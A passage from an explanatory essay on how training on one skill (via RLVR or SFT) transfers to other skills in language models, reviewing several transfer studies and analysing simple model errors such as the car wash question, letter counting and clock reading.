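Results from real language models were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the error on individual words across Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For a few words, the error fell suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several. The hypothesis can explain this if most words depend on many quanta. The researchers acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

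Other work supports the more modest claim that averages hide sudden improvements. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose error changed in similar ways during training. In artificial arithmetic and English text, they found groups that improved abruptly while the overall error fell smoothly. These groups corresponded to recognisable skills.

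The claim that frequency sets the order in which skills are learned is less secure. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model of separate quanta accurately predicts the benefit of larger networks but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other accounts, in which some skills depend on others. In these accounts, simple component tasks are learned before the tasks that combine them, and broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

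Michaud and colleagues list skills as if they were independent, but accept that a network of dependencies may be more realistic. The difference matters for transfer, because training on one skill is more likely to help another if both depend on the same component.

Developers can also add training data for skills that are rare in ordinary text. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that recent progress has come mainly from this added data, and less from models learning more from each example. It estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words and word fragments before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. It also describes companies paying large numbers of specialists to produce examples for individual skills, such as polishing Word documents or drafting securities filings.

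If the essay is right, a model's strengths and weaknesses partly reflect which skills developers chose to pay for. But its evidence is indirect, because it infers the importance of data from how quickly rivals catch up with the leading models, since they can copy a model's outputs more easily than its training methods. Published research and staff moving between companies could also help rivals catch up. The large amount of specialist data shows that developers think it is worth buying, but not how much each dataset improves skills outside its own field.

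## Training on answers that can be checked, and its effect on other skills

Developers can give a model a skill it lacks by buying examples of good work or by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model's own correct attempts at problems. To see how RLVR affects other skills, researchers have trained small models on one subject and tested them on others before and after the training.

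### One step of training

In an RLVR step, the model makes several attempts at a problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each word at random, weighted by its own probabilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used 16 attempts per problem to train a model on mathematics. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

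A widely used method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. For attempt i with reward R_i, it calculates an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

Here R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, R̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare.

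The training program then changes the model's weights in the direction

g = (1/G) Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

G is the number of attempts, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave the word a_t after the text s_t. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The update therefore makes the words of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely.

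If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, leave such groups out of their training. RLVR therefore works best on problems the model already solves some of the time, so its results depend heavily on the starting model.

Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess in a correct attempt earns as much credit as a sound step. Pang and Wang explain how the method can still teach good reasoning. They define a step's contribution as the change it makes to the model's chance of ending with a correct answer, given what it has written so far. A step that raises this chance from 0.25 to 0.60 contributes 0.35, and the contributions in one attempt add up to its reward minus the starting chance. They prove that, with large groups, the update on average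 credits each step in proportion to its contribution. A bad step may appear in a few correct attempts, but training discourages it over many attempts.

### Why mathematics and code get most of the practice

RLVR needs many problems whose answers can be checked easily and reliably. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, and programmers already write tests that show whether code works. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) assembled 456,285 mathematics questions and 504,885 programming tasks from existing datasets for *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Domains Interact* that most published improvements to GRPO come from work on these two subjects.

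In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy proposed that the best predictor of whether AI will automate a task is whether the task can be verified. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Karpathy expects skills that meet these conditions to improve fastest, possibly beyond the best human experts. Other skills have to come from imitation or transfer, and he considers this difference a cause of AI's uneven progress.

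The argument fits the rapid progress in mathematics and the slow progress in real driving, where attempts are expensive and mistakes can be dangerous. But performance on a checkable task improves only if someone sets up the training. A program can draw any number of clocks and label each with the correct time, yet AI models were still weak at reading clocks in early 2026. Verifiability is therefore a better guide to which skills developers could improve quickly than to which ones they have chosen to improve.

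A check may also cover only part of a skill. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right output without showing whether another programmer could understand the code. If transfer is strong, practice on the checkable part may also improve the rest. Otherwise, developers will have to find a way to score each missing part.

### An audit of existing models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics and had received further training in reasoning. They used four benchmarks in each of three groups. The mathematics group ranged from school to olympiad problems. The "other reasoning" group covered science, programming, planning and medical exams. The "non-reasoning" group tested skills such as following formatting instructions and answering questions about a passage.

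They compared each model with the version before this training. For every benchmark, the relative gain is

gain = (score after − score before) / score before

The transferability index is the average gain in another group as a percentage of the average gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (average gain elsewhere) / (average gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that scores in other areas rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that scores in other areas fell on average while mathematics scores rose.

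The detailed results cover 15 different models, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and six by reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Models | Positive index, other reasoning | Positive index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Huan and colleagues report that most of the audited models failed to transfer their gains to other domains. But almost all of these failures were on non-reasoning tasks, and 14 of the 15 models improved on other kinds of reasoning.

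The comparison between training methods is not entirely fair, because all six reinforcement-learning models started as base models, whereas seven of the nine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models had already learned to follow instructions. On tests of following instructions, those seven had more room to get worse and less room to improve than the base models.

One pair of models avoids this problem because both started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and learned from the same questions. The reinforcement-learning version had an index of 262.9 for other reasoning and 38.9 for non-reasoning, compared with 147.7 and −56.6 for the SFT version. But the questions also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, so some of the improvement outside mathematics came from direct training.

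### Mathematics alone, taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned by SFT from solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written, and the researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer. One of these copies trained on solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, which include long stretches of reasoning, and the other on solutions from its "non-thinking" mode. The third copy learned by RLVR and received only a reward for correct answers.

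| Benchmark | Before | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
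| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR model improved on all 12 benchmarks. Each SFT model improved on five and got worse on seven, including programming and every non-reasoning test.

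The transferability index is much less informative than these scores. The RLVR model's relative gains averaged 176% in mathematics (328%, 309%, 45% and 21%) and 148% on the other reasoning tests (35%, 37%, 511% and 7%). Dividing the second average by the first gives an index of 83.9, but the paper reports 79.6.

| Model | Printed index, other reasoning | Recomputed | Recomputed without ACPBench |
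|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

Two of the printed values do not follow from the paper's formula. Both match what you get by dividing gains in percentage points, whereas the third uses relative gains, as the formula requires. When the formula is applied to all three, the thinking SFT model ranks slightly above the RLVR model, which reverses the published order. The paper also reports an average of 60.0 for the RLVR model on the other reasoning tests, but its four scores average 51.0.

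The 511% gain is on ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7. All three trained models rose to between 65 and 70, including the one that hardly improved on the AIME. Guessing on this four-option multiple-choice test would give 25%, so the base model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. Almost any training in answering questions might fix that. Without ACPBench, the RLVR model's index falls to 15, and the thinking SFT model's index is about zero.

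The non-thinking SFT model has the highest index because it improved least at mathematics. The formula divides by the average gain in mathematics, which was only 18% for this model. A model that learned almost no mathematics but happened to improve elsewhere could have an index in the thousands.

The printed non-reasoning indices can in fact be calculated from the scores, apart from rounding. They are 29.3 for RLVR, −41.2 for thinking SFT and −250.2 for non-thinking SFT. Most of the RLVR model's 29.3 comes from CoQA, where it scored 10.0 before training, and without that test its index is 4.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RLVR on mathematics did little damage to this model's other skills, and weaker evidence that it greatly improved them.

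Some of the SFT models' losses may also come from the form of their answers. On HaluEval, a model judges whether content is factual or made up, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, probably because they often gave no usable verdict. That is a failure for a user, but the models may still have had the underlying knowledge.

Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. They measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much next-word probabilities changed. The divergence on IFEval was 0.283 for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.019 for the RLVR model. When the researchers asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, the thinking SFT model also produced a string of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit from its mathematics training.

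A plausible reason is that RLVR trains the model on text it wrote itself, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high, which affects how far the weights move at each update. The experiment does not show how much less damage SFT would have done at a lower learning rate.

### Which subjects help which

Yang and colleagues trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, each on 5,000 problems from one of four areas. The logic problems involved people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table shows the change in score on each area's test, in percentage points.

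| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points or more whatever the training subject, and training on logic problems helped almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Logic and puzzle scores each rose mainly with training on that subject. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so practice of any kind could bring out that ability, but that it had seen far fewer logic problems and puzzles.

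The science gains call for the same caution as the ACPBench results. The model started at 8% to 11% on a four-option test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of each gain may come from learning to give a valid answer. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the starting score on the mathematics test varied from 36.4% to 41.8% between runs that began with the same model.

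Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained it separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries, then tested a compressed version of each trained model on the other three subjects. They reported each result as a lower bound, which the true accuracy meets or exceeds with 95% confidence. Nine of the 12 bounds were higher than the original model's measured accuracy.

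Training on mathematics worked best, helping with all three other subjects and raising the bound for general knowledge to 25.9 points above the original score. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on the others. After SQL training, the bound for mathematics was 4.0 points below the original score, the worst of the 12 results.

A lower bound on accuracy exaggerates losses. With 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, it is about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy. The 4.0-point drop is therefore a drop of about 1.6 points in measured accuracy, and the 0.3-point drop in one of the SQL results is a small rise. Measured accuracy improved in 10 of the 12 cases.

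The two studies disagree about mathematics partly because they tested it differently. Yang and colleagues used MATH500, on which a base model with a lot of latent ability could improve quickly. Zhu and colleagues used questions ranging up to International Mathematical Olympiad level, and their base model got about a quarter of them right. Training on database queries may make a model answer ordinary problems more carefully without making it better at hard ones.

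### Puzzles that helped with hard mathematics

Training on other tasks can still improve a model's performance on hard mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of grid puzzle, such as connecting islands with bridges, and on no mathematics problems. They then tested the model on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, with 32 attempts at each.

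With training, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This measure, pass@32, can be high even for a model that seldom succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. The average success rate of a single attempt, pass@1, rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%, so the trained model could solve more of the problems, but not reliably.

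The 20-point rise came in two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model, which raised pass@32 to 23%. They then trained two copies of it with reinforcement learning. The copy with ordinary training reached 29%, and the copy that also received a bonus for unusual correct solutions reached 36%.

To see what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the model's reasoning into short passages and labelled each one as, for example, computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking from an error. The original model produced only 2.8 passages per mathematics problem. After SFT on puzzles, it produced 19.6 and had begun to check its work and try out hypotheses. These habits are useful for both puzzles and mathematics, which could plausibly explain the transfer.

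Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the average length of the longest run of computing, checking and setting up, but it cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. These drops make sense if the first approach to a training puzzle usually works. On a hard mathematics problem, the first approach often fails, and a model that rarely backtracks is more likely to get stuck. The bonus restored much of the lost hypothesising and backtracking.

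The link between the restored habits and the higher score is tentative. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the patterns of backtracking and new hypotheses the researchers looked for. The model also outscored ordinary training by only seven problems out of 100.

The experiment does not fully separate puzzles from mathematics either. DeepSeek Reasoner is strong at mathematics, so its puzzle solutions probably contain patterns that it learned partly from mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, SFT on those solutions raised pass@1 from 9.4% to 27.0%, and reinforcement learning then added less than three percentage points.

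### A method that disappeared on harder problems

Pang and Wang tested whether a model keeps using a good method when the problems change. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find two different inputs that would produce that output.

Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. The first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and so on, so 3142 and 8142 are both correct inputs. Pang and Wang call this approach derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test them.

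Longer strings make enumeration hopeless. In this example, a random guess is right once in 5ⁿ tries for an output of n digits, which is once in 625 for four digits but once in about 9.8 million for ten. Derivation needs only one more step for each extra digit. Pang and Wang express the difference in bits, the amount by which a solver must narrow down the possibilities:

D = log₂(all candidates / correct candidates)

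Here D is 9.3 bits for four digits and 23.2 bits for ten. Derivation gains 2.3 bits with each additional digit, while a failed guess rules out only one candidate.

The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train the model on 18 functions with outputs of four to six digits, then tested it on six other functions. On problems of the same kind, it reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. It had learned a sound method that worked on functions it had not seen in training.

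The researchers then tested the model on four harder sets of problems. The first asked for three to six answers instead of two, and accuracy stayed above 80%. The second had longer outputs, the third had longer outputs and more answers, and the fourth had functions whose input and output differed in length. On these last three sets, the model used derivation less than half the time, and accuracy on the fourth fell to 6%. In most failures, the model kept listing guesses until it ran out of space.

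Adding a different task to the training restored much of the use of derivation, the better method. Pang and Wang used functions with exactly one input for each output in half the problems. These problems were not clearly harder, and having only one answer made them less like the test problems than the original training was. Yet derivation became almost twice as common, and accuracy improved most on the functions that change length. Control experiments indicated that greater variety or difficulty was not the main reason. Pang and Wang suggest that a problem with only one correct answer rewards guessing less, so the training favours derivation more strongly.

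When the new task made up three-quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate than with an even mix. It chose the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out, because it had less training in finding several answers.

The even mix also helped a little with ordinary mathematics, which was not part of this training for either model. The average over six benchmarks was 35.1% for the original model, 35.9% after training on the first task alone and 39.8% after training on both. Some of these differences rest on very few problems. For instance, the rise from 3.3% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 is from one correct answer to three, out of 30.

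### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on what the base model could already do. RLVR can quickly bring out an ability that pre-training has left half-developed, which would explain why almost any practice helped Qwen3-4B-Base with MATH500. When the model rarely succeeds, RLVR has few correct answers to reinforce. Maniparambil and colleagues' model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so they had to use SFT before reinforcement learning.

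Similarity between tasks also matters, but their subject is a poor guide to it. Grid puzzles and olympiad problems look very different, yet both reward checking and changing course. Pang and Wang's longer problems looked almost the same as the training problems, but the model dropped its method on them. It is more useful to ask whether the new task calls for a method that the training rewarded, and whether the model will still choose it. RLVR strengthens whatever earns rewards on the training problems, which in both the puzzle and the string experiments left the model with weaknesses that showed up only on harder problems.

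The choice of measure can also change how large the transfer appears. Maniparambil and colleagues' main result is a gain of 20 points measured by pass@32 but 1.7 points by pass@1. Their tests covered only mathematics and puzzles and so could not have detected the kind of damage that Huan and colleagues found after SFT. SFT can appear to transfer well in a study that tests only related skills and poorly in one that also tests instruction following.

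### From small models to frontier systems

These experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the audit included models with up to 32 billion. Leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, so their models' other skills seldom depend on mathematics training alone to improve.

Yang and colleagues' tests of mixed training come closest to that situation. Training on science and then on mathematics cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while the opposite order raised it to 40.8%. A model trained on a mix of subjects from the start scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% for models trained on that subject alone. Mixing therefore avoided most of the interference, though it slightly lowered the mathematics score.

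Larger models may lose less on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues tested two pairs of SFT models that differed mainly in size. In the first pair, the non-reasoning index was −166.3 for the smaller model and −36.8 for the larger. In the second, it was −34.6 for the smaller and −24.5 for the larger. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend or to extend one to models many times larger.

Evidence from frontier systems is indirect. Claude Fable 5.2's reported progress on unfamiliar robot tasks suggests some transfer, and GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains in mathematics and the life sciences suggest that transfer is limited, but neither result comes from a controlled comparison. A company could test transfer directly by training two copies of a large model on the same mixture of subjects, except for one subject left out of the second copy's training, and comparing how both perform on that subject.

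## Simple errors taken apart

In training experiments, researchers make a known change to a model and look for its effects on other skills. They can also start with a wrong answer and work back to the step that failed. This is easiest when a question is so simple that only one or two steps could have gone wrong, as in the five errors below. These errors have different causes, and fixing one may do nothing for the others. They still look alike to a person, because few adults would expect any of them from a system that solves hard mathematics.

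### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking because the distance is short, but walking would leave the car at home.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI systems. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

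| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

A single run can overstate or understate a model's reliability. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, on the grounds that producing a walker's food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten repeats it made the same argument but chose walking. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, got the single run wrong but was right in six of the ten repeats.

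Some people also get this question wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but his results give 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. The human result suggests that the wording is somewhat misleading for anyone answering quickly. But 33 models got it wrong every time, which is a more consistent failure than haste would produce.

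Critics of AI also tend to try a free chatbot and mistake it for the best one available. Wunderlich's results partly support this objection, since only one of nine Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed. Yet Google's lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2 was always wrong. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so some models might have done better with more reasoning.

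### The distance and the purpose of the trip

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured which part of the question produces the wrong answer. They used seven open models, because these reveal the exact probability of each possible next word. Their score compares the two answers:

s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive))

A positive score means the model favours walking. For a car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. Even at 2.2, "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive".

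The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time and recorded how much the score changed. They changed either the distance, from "just 100m away from my home" to 100 kilometres, or the goal, from washing the car to buying a coffee. In the six models that recommended walking, the average effect of the new distance was 8.7 to 38 times that of the new goal.

These figures, in which distance seems to count many times as much as purpose, depend on the replacement phrases. Nobody would walk 100 kilometres, whereas buying a coffee only removes the reason to take the car. When the researchers used vaguer phrases, "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ratio only as rough evidence that the distance mattered more.

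The conclusions are based on another experiment, which varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to a nearby coffee shop is sensible, but the car always has to be at the car wash. A model that accounted for this would score below zero for the car wash at every distance.

Instead, each model's two curves had much the same shape, with the car-wash curve somewhat lower. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, began to prefer driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip influenced the answer, but only as one more consideration weighed against the short distance.

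OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six versions of the car wash question, but its curves followed the same pattern. It only slightly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so even a modest effect from the purpose of washing the car was enough to change its answer. That purpose lowered its score by 2.5 on average, compared with 10.1 for Qwen3-4B, which got every version wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it had a weaker preference for walking, not because it gave more weight to the car.

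Prompts that make a model write down its task can supply the missing step. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Heejin Jo had a model describe the situation and the task before answering. In one version of the experiment, the model correctly chose driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the three it failed.

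The remedy can fail when the prompt contains other instructions. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same template worked in all 100 trials when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6's only instruction. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it worked in 0 of 20 trials and 6 of 20 trials.

### How far the car wash error extends

Li and colleagues also gave 14 models 142 everyday questions that each contained an unstated requirement. The models averaged 84.2% correct, and their weakness was fairly specific. They averaged only 61.5% on questions where some object has to be at the destination, as the car does, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of requirement.

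*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Its 1,145 questions describe impossible plans and include numbers that suggest a calculation, such as the cost of refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time.

The objection that these are trick questions is fair here, because Wu and colleagues made questions less obvious when a strong reasoning model answered them correctly, and kept the ones that models got wrong. They say the benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

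The error persisted in mid-2026. When Li and colleagues asked ten models in July whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so their results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Counting letters

Language models used to be notorious for counting two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. Before a model processes the word, software divides it into tokens, which might be "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each with a number. These numbers do not show the letters inside each token, so to count the r's, the model must have learned from other text how each token is spelled.

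Writing the word out letter by letter solves this, because each letter then becomes its own token. A model that reasons before answering can do this itself. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used letter counting to check the reasoning settings of six models before a study of automated shopping, reported in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. The models got 80.3% of the counts right with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set to high. Splitting words into tokens therefore makes letters hard to count in a single step, but not impossible to count.

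The models behind the 80.3% average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100% with or without reasoning. If all six models answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 70% without reasoning. Anthropic's models may have learned spelling unusually well or had practice at counting letters, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

Models like these now make the error mostly when they answer without reasoning. But the experiment does not prove that tokens cause it, because reasoning could also correct other mistakes. A stricter test would keep reasoning off and compare "strawberry" with the same word written with spaces between its letters.

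### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

In 2024, Karpathy gave the example of a model that judged 9.11 to be bigger than 9.9. With two decimal places, 9.9 becomes 9.90, which is more than 9.11. The wrong answer comes from comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers, 11 and 9. The same rule correctly puts version 9.11 of a program after version 9.9, and verse 11 of a chapter after verse 9.

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce examined a nearly identical error, in comparing 9.8 and 9.11, made by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its software shows which of a model's neurons, or small internal units, are active while it answers. These included groups associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly. This is stronger evidence than the activity alone because it shows that the neurons contributed to the mistake,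 though other models may make the same mistake for different reasons.

A similar method suggests that some letter-counting errors have little to do with tokens, the obvious explanation. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the organisation, had asked Llama how many "rs" there are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. The active neurons included groups linked to currency and Indian cities, so the model may have read "rs" as the abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two. The evidence is one person's anecdote.

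Current models probably make this mistake rarely, because they can rewrite 9.9 as 9.90 while reasoning and they handle much harder arithmetic. This is an inference from their other abilities, and a model that answers without reasoning could still make the mistake.

### Remarks that do not affect the answer

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

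The researchers turned 100 school problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They then added remarks that seemed relevant but did not change the answer.

| Model | Without the remark | With the remark | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
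| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

These models could clearly do most of the arithmetic. The step that fails is deciding which statements call for a calculation.

To test whether examples would help, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant remark, before each question. Several models did no better, although some that were weaker on the original problems improved considerably. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved problems that did contain irrelevant remarks made no difference.

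Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason formally. A narrower explanation is also possible. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed to solve it, so a model could learn to use them all. That habit would produce the wrong answer about the kiwis even in a model that reasoned well about other things.

Some of the altered problems could mislead people too. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also assume that the donation affects the answer. The researchers did not give the problems to people, so it is unknown what share of the errors people would also make.

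Studies of newer models differ on how much irrelevant information still matters. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that reason by default were more accurate than those with no reasoning mode, but the passage lowered their accuracy just as much.

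*DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise their conclusions, provides evidence to the contrary. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of irrelevant updates on easy problems, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1 and 0.2% for Qwen3-32B. The studies' results may differ because an update arrives when the model already has an answer, whereas the passage in an exam task is there while the model is still working out what matters. Neither study used school arithmetic, so they do not show how current models would do on the kiwi problem.

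### Reading clocks

Alek Safar designed ClockBench to be easy for people and hard for AI. As The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* explains, he made 180 clocks with 36 faces that vary in numerals and orientation. He made them from scratch so that they would not already be in the models' training data. The test has four questions for each clock, 720 in total. In 2025, five people averaged 89.1%, and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%.

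Scores then rose quickly. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL leads one version of the leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4%. In Stanford HAI's report, GPT-5.4 scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models have probably passed GPT-5.4's score.

Working out the time from the angles of a clock's hands takes only simple arithmetic. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand 30 degrees an hour. If the minute hand is 90 degrees past the twelve, it is 90/6 = 15 minutes past the hour. If the hour hand is at 97.5 degrees, 97.5/30 = 3.25 hours have passed since twelve, so the time is 3:15. A model that can solve olympiad geometry should manage this arithmetic. If it misreads a clock, it more likely failed to find the hands, tell them apart or judge their angles.

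The leaderboard gives this explanation some support. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 with high reasoning scored only 11.1%. The standard version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while its "thinking" version scored 14.4%. The versions in each pair may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, extra reasoning nearly eliminated mistakes in counting letters, but it cannot recover a detail that the model failed to pick up from an image, and there is no sign that it helped with clocks.

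The human baseline is less solid than the three similar figures of about 90% might suggest, because the original came from only five people. Those five also got about one question in ten wrong, so some of the clocks are awkward to read, but that doesn't explain most of the original gap.

### Sorting the causes

The table groups the errors by their most likely cause and gives a test for each. If the suggested change removes the error, the explanation is probably correct.

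| Likely cause | Example | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Counting letters | Put a space between every two letters |
| Learned shortcut | Car wash, 9.11, smaller kiwis | Remove the cue, such as the short distance |
| Perception | Reading clocks | Describe the angles of the hands in words |
| Missing tool | Timing a run | Add a stopwatch to the harness |
| Misread intent | Loaves and muffins | Explain what the answer is for |

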